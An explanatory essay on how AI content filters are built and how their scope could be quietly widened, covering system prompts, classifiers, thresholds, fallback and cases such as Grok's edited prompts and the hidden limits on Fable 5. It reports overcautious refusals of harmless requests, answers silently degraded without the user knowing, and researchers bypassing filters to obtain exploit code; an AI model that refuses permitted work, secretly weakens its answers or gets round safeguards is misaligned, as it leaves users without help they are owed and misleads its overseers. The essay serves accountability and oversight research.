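# Making AI content filters auditable so that their scope cannot be quietly widened

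## What is an AI content filter, and what decides its scope?

An AI content filter is any part of an AI system that blocks, weakens or redirects a request or an answer because of its content. Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run several of these filters at once. They built the strictest ones to keep dangerous help, such as laboratory methods for a biological weapon or working attack code, from people who would misuse it. But a company could use the same software to filter criticism of a government or praise for a competitor, and the user would see much the same thing.

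A company's refusal policy is its set of written rules for what the system should decline. The scope is the set of requests and answers that the whole system actually blocks, weakens or redirects. Training, hidden instructions, additional software and a few numerical settings all shape the scope, and the company can change any of them without changing the policy. Quiet widening is an expansion of the scope that the company does not announce.

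### One request, four layers

Suppose a pharmacology student using the Claude app asks Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, how laboratories isolate the part of a snake's venom that lowers blood pressure. The question is legitimate. Scientists developed the hypertension drug captopril from work of this kind, an example from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It also falls under toxicology, a field in which Anthropic restricts its stronger models.

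Anthropic's software adds a system prompt before the student's message, a long text with instructions on how the model should behave. The app does not display this prompt, but Anthropic publishes the main part online. The prompt for Fable 5, a more capable model than the Opus line, appears in English on a Russian-language page, Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its section on refusals forbids providing technical details for weapons, however the user frames the request, and working on malicious code, even for education. Anthropic can change such a rule by editing the text, without training the model, so a new rule could take effect the same day.

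The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts of Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. He found a new ban on reproducing lyrics, poems or book passages, even in part, and another on drawing any known character. Neither ban concerns weapons. He suspects a link to a lawsuit by two music publishers that had made the news days before. Prompts can also shape how a model discusses a topic without making it refuse. In August 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a passage of the Opus 5 prompt about US export controls that had briefly shut off two Anthropic models. Because the events came after the model's training, Anthropic supplied the facts in the prompt and instructed the model to describe the controls fairly and give no personal opinion.

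Anthropic does not publish the system prompts of its coding and office products, and the published prompt for the app is incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation, it recited rules that are not in the published prompt and attributed them to other blocks of instructions. A model's report on its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits a feature that clearly exists. A business that builds an app on another company's model also adds its own system prompt, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that runs through OpenAI, developers and users. Whoever wrote the instruction, the student sees an ordinary answer or a polite refusal, with no sign of what caused it.

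Trained refusals are the second layer. During training, the company rewards the model for declining certain requests, so that refusing them becomes part of the model itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained its Astra model on synthetic examples, examples from real use and mixtures of the two, so that it would not produce biological, chemical or cybersecurity content that OpenAI's safety policies disallow. Some of those policies are internal. Changing trained refusals normally requires more training and testing, which makes this the slowest layer to change. The exception is a stricter boundary that OpenAI also trained into Astra and can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. With it on, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests (those with both defensive and harmful uses) that it would otherwise answer, so the same request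 can be answered for one user and refused for another. Trained refusals can also be hard to notice, because the model may write a fluent reply that leaves out the useful part, and nothing in the interface marks the omission.

Classifiers form the third layer. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores a request or an answer and triggers a block if the score passes a set threshold. On Opus 5.5, classifiers run on every request, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains to customers, and they check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. A document that the student only attached can therefore trigger a block. Other classifiers check the answer while the model generates it. Some of OpenAI's classifiers look for patterns in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating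 text. When they find a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a second check decides whether to resume or block it.

Content filters rarely block most users' requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic tried on a month of real traffic to its Sonnet 4.5 model. A classifier that uses very little compute passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger one, and the two together flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At that rate, a person could use the product for months without being blocked, and would struggle to notice if the filter began blocking new kinds of requests.

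The student's question will probably trigger the biology classifier. The fourth layer, fallback, then hands the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic re-runs the request on Opus 5, shows a notice that the model has changed, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. It reserves outright blocks for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic decides which model handles each category of flagged request, and can change that routing on its own servers.

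The notice appears in Anthropic's own apps. Programmers who use the model through its API, the interface for other software, get a simpler reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a reply that has the stop reason "refusal" and usually gives a category, such as "cyber", "bio" or the catch-all "general_harms", but may leave it blank. Fallback to a weaker model is off unless the developer enables it. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, though every response names the model that answered. Once a conversation has fallen back, its later turns can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. The person using the developer's app may see none of this information. An earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, warned developers that a classifier could cut off an answer without a refusal message and that they had to supply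 one. Depending on the developer, the student might see an explanation, half a sentence, or a complete answer from a weaker model with no sign of the switch.

### How a company makes a classifier

The process begins with a written category, called the classifier target. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the method that Anthropic's later systems build on in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, "purifying restricted chemicals" was listed as harmful and "explaining high-school chemistry" as harmless. They then had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category, so that each example came with a label. They created more examples using translations, paraphrases and known tricks for evading filters, and added ordinary harmless messages to reduce needless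 blocks. They trained a model on this material to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The version that checks answers updates its estimate after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. On real traffic to Claude, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Labels can also come from other sources. For its moderation classifier, which is free for developers, OpenAI combines anonymized real data, expert annotation and synthetic examples, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A newer type of classifier takes the written policy as an input and reasons from it case by case. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled samples can still outperform this type.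 However, editing the policy text can change what the newer type blocks without retraining. OpenAI uses a similar model as the second stage of its checks on Astra.

Changing the target of a conventional classifier takes longer. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then narrowed the block in August 2026. Anthropic says its staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to exempt benign uses, consulting experts, producing new training data, and retraining and testing the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic announced this change, but a developer could use the same steps to widen a filter's scope without announcing it.

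### What a threshold does

A classifier makes a mistake when it blocks a harmless message (a false positive) or lets a harmful one through (a false negative). The threshold sets the balance between these two kinds of mistake.

The classifier gives each message x a score s(x), and the system blocks every message that scores above a threshold t. The blocked set is B(t) = {x : s(x) > t}. If the company lowers the threshold to t′, the system still blocks every message in B(t) and also blocks those scoring above t′ and up to t. Lowering the threshold therefore never shrinks the blocked set, and in practice it nearly always enlarges it.

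When traffic is heavy, even a low false positive rate blocks many harmless messages. Suppose a company's users send a billion harmless messages a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its classifier wrongly blocks one million of them. If the company lowers the threshold until the rate reaches 1%, the classifier blocks ten million. The company has edited one number without changing the policy text or the classifier. Now suppose users also send 10,000 dangerous messages a day, of which the classifier catches 95% at the first threshold and 99% at the second. Lowering the threshold stops 400 more dangerous messages a day and wrongly blocks nine million more harmless ones.

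That trade may still be defensible where one missed message could contribute to a catastrophe, which was roughly Anthropic's reasoning at the launch of Fable 5. The company describes blocking a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found the same trade when it tested safeguarded versions of two successive OpenAI models on biology requests. According to the results, which OpenAI published in the Astra system card, refusals of harmful requests rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, while refusals of benign requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. The two systems differed in many ways, so a change in threshold may account for little of this.

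Google lets developers set some thresholds themselves. In the Gemini API, according to Google's *Safety settings*, a developer can have the hate speech filter block only content with a high probability of being hate speech, or medium and above, or low and above, or can turn it off, which is the default for recent models. The definition of hate speech is identical at every setting. (Some blocks, such as those for child safety, are not adjustable.)

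In other cases the company chooses the threshold, and the written category does not determine it. Cunningham and colleagues first chose a tolerable rate of interruption, then set the thresholds for several of their classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's moderation classifier returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, but OpenAI's information for developers does not give the thresholds. It gives accuracy as the area under a precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so readers cannot tell from it which threshold produces the flags.

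### Hashes and signatures

Proposals for making any of this checkable often use two tools from cryptography. One is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, but changing a comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 value, or to work back from the value to the file except by guessing the file and checking. Anthropic already uses hashes in its fallback system. To recognize a conversation that has fallen back before, it stores a hash of the conversation's earlier part and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages.

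A digital signature ties a file to whoever issued it. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature for a particular file and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching secret key signed exactly that file. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, so the signer cannot easily disown the file later.

A company could hash and sign its refusal policy, classifiers and thresholds, and anyone who kept the signed hashes could detect a later substitution. The hashes and signatures don't show that the company's servers ever used those files. Evidence that they did would give an at-least guarantee, meaning that the declared filter ran. Ruling out quiet widening requires an at-most guarantee, meaning that nothing beyond the declared filter ran. This is much harder to give because it must exclude every other instruction,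 model and setting that the company could have placed between the student's question and the answer.

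## Have filters been widened quietly before?

Yes, but few cases are confirmed. The clearest dates from February 2025, when someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok to disregard sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. xAI did not announce the change, and users discovered it. Two other well-documented cases are less clear-cut. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with limits that users could not see in operation, but it had described them in a public document. In 2011 an English court widened the internet provider BT's filtering, but did so in public. It ordered BT to block a piracy site, which BT could do with Cleanfeed, a system it had built to block child abuse images.

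### Grok's instructions

People often ask Grok to settle arguments on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, users discovered that a change to Grok's system prompt had stopped it from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee had acted without approval.

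Babuschkin also said that xAI leaves its prompts unprotected, as Willison noted, so that users can see what the company asks Grok to do. That probably helped users trace the change to its cause, but it would not have helped if the change had been to a classifier or a threshold, because neither is text that a chatbot can repeat.

Removing the instruction did not fully restore the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as additional training or adjusted probabilities for particular outputs. When someone asked xAI to be open about those too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The tests are weak evidence of such controls, since an ordinary model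 update or different search results could also have softened the answers. But nobody outside xAI could rule out a second control, because they could read only the prompt.

A much more noticeable incident began on May 14, 2025, when Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document it, and CNBC reproduced the behavior. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. By then many of the replies had disappeared from X, and The Decoder thought X had deleted them systematically.

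The instruction pushed a topic into answers instead of keeping one out, so it was not a filter. But it shows how easily one person could change what a widely used chatbot told everyone, despite an xAI review process meant to prevent this. It also came to light only because the result was absurd. If the instruction had slanted Grok's answers about South African politics without affecting those about unrelated topics such as baseball, it might have lasted for months. Platformer expected later interventions of this kind to be subtler and more personalized.

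xAI promised three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists: it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not edit a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can check only the first of these.

xAI's published record of Grok's prompts had a gap within two months. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found no such line in the history of the published prompts. He thought the line was missing because xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and suggested that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. xAI still used GitHub that month to publish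 a correction telling Grok to reach its own conclusions instead of adopting the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI (Willison, 2025).

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, still credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts and found no such transparency at Google DeepMind or Meta. But the updates seem to have stopped at about that time. xAI's GitHub page, where the company now calls itself SpaceXAI, listed the Grok prompts as last updated on November 18, 2025, and three other collections as updated on September 10, 2026. In spring 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. The published Grok prompts are probably out of date, but xAI may conceivably have left the prompts unchanged for ten months, and readers have no way to tell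 which is true.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model. Page 13 described a restriction on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity, "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer such requests less well rather than hand them to another model.

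The passage named three ways Anthropic could do this: modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors, or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors adjust the model's internal activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves without retraining the whole of it. All three weaken an answer without any visible refusal. They are also hard to implement well. Anthropic reports in a later section of its *System Card* (2026) that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model.

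Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Those organizations may have been affected much more than the overall figure suggests. If they accounted for 0.1% of traffic and all of the affected requests, Anthropic would have been weakening about 30% of their requests. They probably send far more traffic than average, which would make the true share lower. At launch, Anthropic also announced that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That figure would not have revealed the weakening, because sessions with secretly weakened answers would have counted as having no fallback.

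People discovered the limits by reading the card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credits Jonathon Ready with pointing out the passage and objects to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" on a subject where Anthropic has its own interests. The protest began within hours of the release and centered on that passage, not on any weakened answer that a user had caught. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that some of the protest came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

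Anthropic backed down late the next evening, saying that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to the older Opus 4.8, as biology and cybersecurity requests already did. It apologized and said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also revised the system card. A changelog dated June 11 records that the safeguards have changed, but the new version omits the original description, which survives in quotations such as Willison's.

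Anthropic justified the restriction itself on safety grounds. In a February 2026 risk report, it had said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban in software would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

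Anthropic also gave a practical reason for hiding the limits, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so the developer needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic ship the model quickly with very few false positives.

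Critics thought that the limits protected Anthropic's business. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called them "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He accepted the visible filters on biology and cybersecurity as consistent with the company's stated aims, and asked why AI research did not have the same kind of classifier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research. He therefore thought the restriction would only increase the company's lead, without slowing progress at the frontier.

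*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, took a middle position. It accepted that the motive might be partly competitive, but argued that this was a legitimate reason for a company to restrict its own product. It said the serious mistake was the secrecy, which Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours.

Anthropic's explanation only partly answers Lambert's question. The company was just as short of time with biology, and there it chose a broad but visible block. It could have done the same for AI development, but that would have annoyed many programmers, who are important customers. Its choice of a hidden limit is therefore consistent with a commercial motive as well as a safety one. In a heading in the revised card, Anthropic calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards", though a heading is weak evidence of intent. Inspecting the filter could not have shown which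 motive was stronger, because it would have worked the same way in either case.

The reversal made the restriction visible to users, but the same subject remained restricted. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. The visible version may affect more requests than the hidden one did, since Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

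Whether this counts as quiet widening depends on what a company has to announce. Anthropic published the rule on the day it took effect, but only in a long technical document, and it designed the rule so that nobody would know when it applied to them. Even a customer who had read page 13 could not have distinguished a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. If Anthropic had left the paragraph out, people would have had no passage to protest about, and the limits might still be in effect.

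### From child abuse images to film piracy

Cleanfeed is an older example of a filter that acquired a second purpose. BT, Britain's largest internet provider, switched it on in 2004 to block web addresses on a list of child abuse material kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, a private body. No statute required BT to do this. *Internet blocking law and governance in the United Kingdom* (McIntyre, 2014) examines how government pressure shaped the arrangement without an express basis in legislation.

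In December 2010 the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a members-only site that helped people find pirated films. A spokesman told the Telegraph that the association chose BT because it was the largest provider and, through Cleanfeed, "already has the technology in place" (quoted in ISPreview's *Film Industry Takes UK ISP BT to Court*, 2011). The association hoped other providers would take note of the result.

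The judge, Mr Justice Arnold, sided with the studios in July 2011. It was the first time that an English court had ordered an internet provider to block such a site under copyright law, according to Out-Law's *High Court forces BT to block links to pirate site*. Having Cleanfeed had weakened BT's defense. According to a published summary of the judgment in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, BT had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems and could not now deny it. A provider without a filter could at least have argued that the studios were asking it to build one.

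The terms of the order followed in October, and SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) prints them. BT had 14 days to start blocking the site and could comply by using Cleanfeed. The order also covered any other address whose sole or main purpose was to give access to Newzbin2. The studios or their agents could add the site's addresses by notifying BT in writing, apparently without returning to the judge each time, and the terms did not require anyone to publish those notices. So although the court extended the filter openly, the public could not see exactly what BT was blocking as a result. The large providers did not agree to publish more about the orders against them until December 2014.

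BT called the judgment "helpful", because it had always insisted that copyright owners should have to convince a court first. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, warned that providers would end up blocking legitimate material. Arnold thought the studios were unlikely to seek ever more orders, and expected them to concentrate on the worst infringers. But by February 2012 record companies were in court asking for a block on another file-sharing site. In late 2014 the owners of luxury brands asked for orders against sites selling counterfeit goods, as 5RB's *Supreme Court win for ISPs in web-blocking costs case* (2018) recounts. The copyright statute did not cover trade marks, so they relied on a different legal power, and they also obtained their orders. When that case reached the Supreme Court in 2018, the providers disputed only who should pay for the blocking.

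Researchers whom the Oxford Internet Institute interviewed about internet blocking suggested that child protection can serve as a way to add other material to blocklists, a process often called mission creep. Critics later made a similar argument against Apple's abandoned plan to scan users' photos for child abuse images. The Newzbin2 case supports their claim that a working filter attracts new uses, but it is weaker evidence that those uses will be secret. The studios had to identify the site, prove infringement and persuade a judge, and BT could contest all of it. A company that owns both the AI model and the filter can add a category without any of these steps.

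### Newer reports, and changes that people merely dislike

In the most specific allegation from late 2026, The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) claims that Google tightened the Gemini app's filters without notice in an update around August 26. Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users complained on Google's support forums that the app now refused harmless fiction and role-play, and one reported that it had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. Reviewers on the Play Store gave the app an average of 3.86 stars after the update, down from 4.66 before it.

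These complaints make a change plausible, but they don't show what Google changed, since a lower threshold, a new model or a software fault could each produce the same refusals. The article also relies on a tester's report that the filters blocked harmless creative work while missing explicit images. That report appeared on August 9, more than two weeks before the update, so if it is accurate, at least some of the problem predates the update.

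Another case from 2026 has better evidence but does not involve a filter. In August, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that xAI's machine-written encyclopedia had stopped reviewing edits. These outside researchers exposed a change that the company had not disclosed, but only about four months after it began.

Many complaints about AI filters are not about quiet widening but about restrictions that the company has announced and that users can see working. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch and being downgraded to the weaker model. Anthropic corrected this bad result within days, but it had announced the restriction, and the user could see from the on-screen notice what had happened. The ban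 on song lyrics in Fable 5.1's published prompt falls between the two kinds, because anyone could read the rule but only a comparison with the previous prompt showed that it was new.

The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to quiet widening, because a clumsy visible filter produces many while a narrow hidden one may produce none. Surveys of what chatbots refuse can't show widening either unless there is an earlier measurement to compare them with. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study which found that major models are likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders. Such a result can reveal unannounced political refusals, but on its own it can't show whether a company added them recently or the model has always behaved that way.

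## What would a company have to pin down?

Before a company can bind itself to a scope, it has to define that scope precisely enough for outsiders to detect a breach. Let S(t) be the set of all inputs that the whole system blocks, weakens or redirects at time t. The widening from one version of the system to the next is S(t+1) \ S(t), the set of inputs in S(t+1) but not in S(t). Widening is quiet if the company does not announce it.

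This definition counts new members of the set, even if the set shrinks overall. If 1,000 of a day's biology requests fall back to a weaker model before an update and 150 do so after it, the update may have removed 850 requests from the set and added none, or removed 900 and added 50. Both would appear as an 85% cut, the figure Anthropic gave for its biology filter in August 2026. Nothing suggests Anthropic added a topic on purpose, but retraining a classifier usually changes which requests it misclassifies, so the filter probably did widen slightly.

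An input has to include more than the user's words, because the account, the country, attached files and earlier messages can all change the result. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organizations. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two access tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Whether a question is inside S(t) can therefore depend on the customer. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a tester needs a rule such as "refused in at least five of ten tries".

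Weakened answers are the hardest to classify, because an answer is weaker only in comparison with what the same model would have written without the filter, and normally only the company can produce the unfiltered answer. S(t) also leaves out how harshly the system treats each input. In June 2026 Anthropic redirected flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, and by August it was redirecting biology requests to the newer Opus 5. If it had switched to a much weaker model instead, users would have gotten worse answers, but S(t) would have stayed the same. So a company has to state both which inputs are in S(t) and what happens to them.

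### Why no published sentence fixes the scope

After restoring public access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a description of its cybersecurity classifiers. One rule blocks "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. What the rule covers therefore depends on other companies' products. When a rival releases a stronger model, some flaws stop being high-uplift even though the rule's wording has not changed. Someone also has to decide which models count as widely available, what "easily" means, and how to treat a request whose difficulty nobody knows in advance.

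Other rules depend on facts that are missing from the request. Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and criminals use many of the same methods without permission. Anthropic explains that the difference lies in who is doing the work and what authorization they have. A classifier that reads only the conversation usually cannot verify either.

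A classifier learns from labeled examples and extrapolates to requests that nobody labeled, so two classifiers trained for the same written category can block different things, even if the category is worded perfectly clearly. To keep the scope fixed, a company would have to pin down at least the following.

| What the company leaves open | A quiet widening that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Policy text | The company adds "content that undermines public trust" to its internal policy and leaves the public version alone. |
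| Category definitions | It extends "influence operations" to cover ordinary campaign leaflets. |
| Labeling guidelines | It tells labelers to mark questions about protest tactics as incitement, and the next classifier learns from those labels. |
| Weights of the classifiers and the main model | It retrains them to catch criticism of its own products, under an existing category name. |
| Thresholds | It lowers the blocking score from 0.9 to 0.6, which catches many borderline requests. |
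| System prompts | It adds a line telling the model to keep answers about a certain politician short and general. |
| Fallback rules | It starts sending questions about a lawsuit against the company to a weaker model, without any refusal. |
| Exceptions by country or customer | It turns on a political filter in one country, where testers based elsewhere will not see it. |

A company could pin down all eight and still add another component, such as a new classifier or a program that edits finished answers, so it also has to pin down the list of components and declare it complete. For example, in its launch post for Fable 5, quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic named classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers). It promised to inform users whenever one of these classifiers triggered a fallback. That promise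 was accurate, but the hidden limits on AI development worked by other means, so a customer who took the three subjects as a full list would have been wrong.

### At-least and at-most guarantees

Let D be the set of inputs the company declares it will filter. An at-least guarantee means D ⊆ S(t), so the system filters everything in the declared set. An at-most guarantee means S(t) ⊆ D, so the system filters nothing outside it.

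A company can meet an at-least guarantee by blocking too much. A system that refused every request would meet it, and Anthropic came close to this in one field when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The guarantee therefore does not prevent a filter's scope from widening, and pressure to meet the guarantee can cause it to widen.

Safety regulators usually want the at-least guarantee because they worry about the one dangerous answer that gets through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports, for example, that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier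 that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic announced the increase but did not quantify it. It also reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration, and that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. If that is right, the government's concern about a missed block led Anthropic to widen its filter to stop answers that people could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic did this publicly, but an official who checked only for missed blocks would have seen only an improvement.

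Detecting censorship requires an at-most guarantee, which is harder to test because the tester does not know where to look. A tester can check that a system blocks help with ransomware by writing a few thousand requests about ransomware and counting the answers that get through. But checking that the system blocks nothing undeclared requires searching every other subject, because the company could have hidden an extra category in any of them, such as a strike at one of its suppliers or a rival's new product.

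Mistakes make this harder still, because no real classifier satisfies S(t) ⊆ D exactly. A workable at-most guarantee has to allow some rate of error, and a small hidden category can fit within that allowance. In the earlier example, a service wrongly blocks one million of its billion harmless messages a day. If the company secretly blocked a political topic that made up 0.001% of the traffic, it would add 10,000 blocks and raise the total by only 1%. The overall error rate would not reveal this, but sorting the wrongful blocks by subject might, because honest mistakes should cluster near the declared categories.

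### What companies publish now

In its description of the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic divides requests into four classes and gives examples of each. It aims to block all "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system. It also expects to block "high-risk dual use", including penetration testing and developing exploits, until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them. It does not intend to block "benign use", such as debugging or installing patches, and says any such blocks come mostly from the safety margin.

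This detail supports an at-least guarantee much better than an at-most one. A tester who gets an answer to a request in the first two classes has found a failure, but one who gets a refusal in the other two has found almost nothing, because Anthropic has already said that such refusals will happen. Anthropic could raise the share of low-risk requests it blocks from, say, 40% to 70%, and "a large fraction" would still be true. It can adjust the safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, but gives no figure for it.

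Anthropic also lists related subjects that these classifiers do not cover, including fraud, cheating in games and scraping websites. It says that separate classifiers block some of them, but not which. It warns that the cybersecurity classifiers "might change over time" and that it may add items to the prohibited class, but it does not promise to announce each change.

When Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August 2026, it left a similar gap. It named virology, toxicology and molecular design as fields in which Fable 5 would still fall back, and said users should see far fewer fallbacks on lab results, symptoms and classroom biology. But it summarized the classifier's new constitution without publishing the text. If Anthropic later counted questions about pesticide residues in food as toxicology, the public description would still be accurate.

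OpenAI's main public document of this kind is the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Its great strength is that OpenAI keeps every version released since February 2025 in a public repository. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarizes revisions from September, October and December 2025 and August 2026. Some of these widened what the models should refuse. In December 2025, for instance, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 under which the model should decline violent or sexualized role-play.

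The archive matters because a company's own summary can be vague. OpenAI wrote that the revision of October 29, 2026 "adjusts some behavioral defaults", without naming them, in a release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Readers could compare the old and new texts instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a line-by-line comparison and concluded that the two were similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI had already said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post about every update, so comparisons like this may be the only way to notice some changes.

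OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that published rules constrain the company because they force any change to be explicit. That constraint applies only to the rules in the document, which OpenAI says covers "the model, not the entire product" and leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Separate classifiers and enforcement systems can therefore change without any edit to the Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also points out that unless the company commits to keeping its full spec public, it could start using a secret one next year without breaking any promise.

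The Spec does contain one at-most promise. OpenAI pledges that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. An instruction like the one that shielded Musk and Trump in Grok would break this pledge. But the pledge covers only one of the eight items in the table, and outsiders cannot check it without seeing the system messages.

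They also can't infer a secret rule from behavior that departs from the Spec. The Spec usually describes the behavior OpenAI wants up to three months ahead, so a model may not have caught up, and training can also teach it the wrong behavior by accident. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured the gap with 596 short conversations on 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, graded all the replies, including its own. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, reached 87%, which means it failed in nearly 80 conversations. Many clauses concern style or honesty rather than refusals, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Still, among that many ordinary failures, one caused by a secret rule would not stand out.

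### Asking the model for its rules

If the published documents are incomplete, a user might ask the model what it refuses. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how closely such answers match behavior in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

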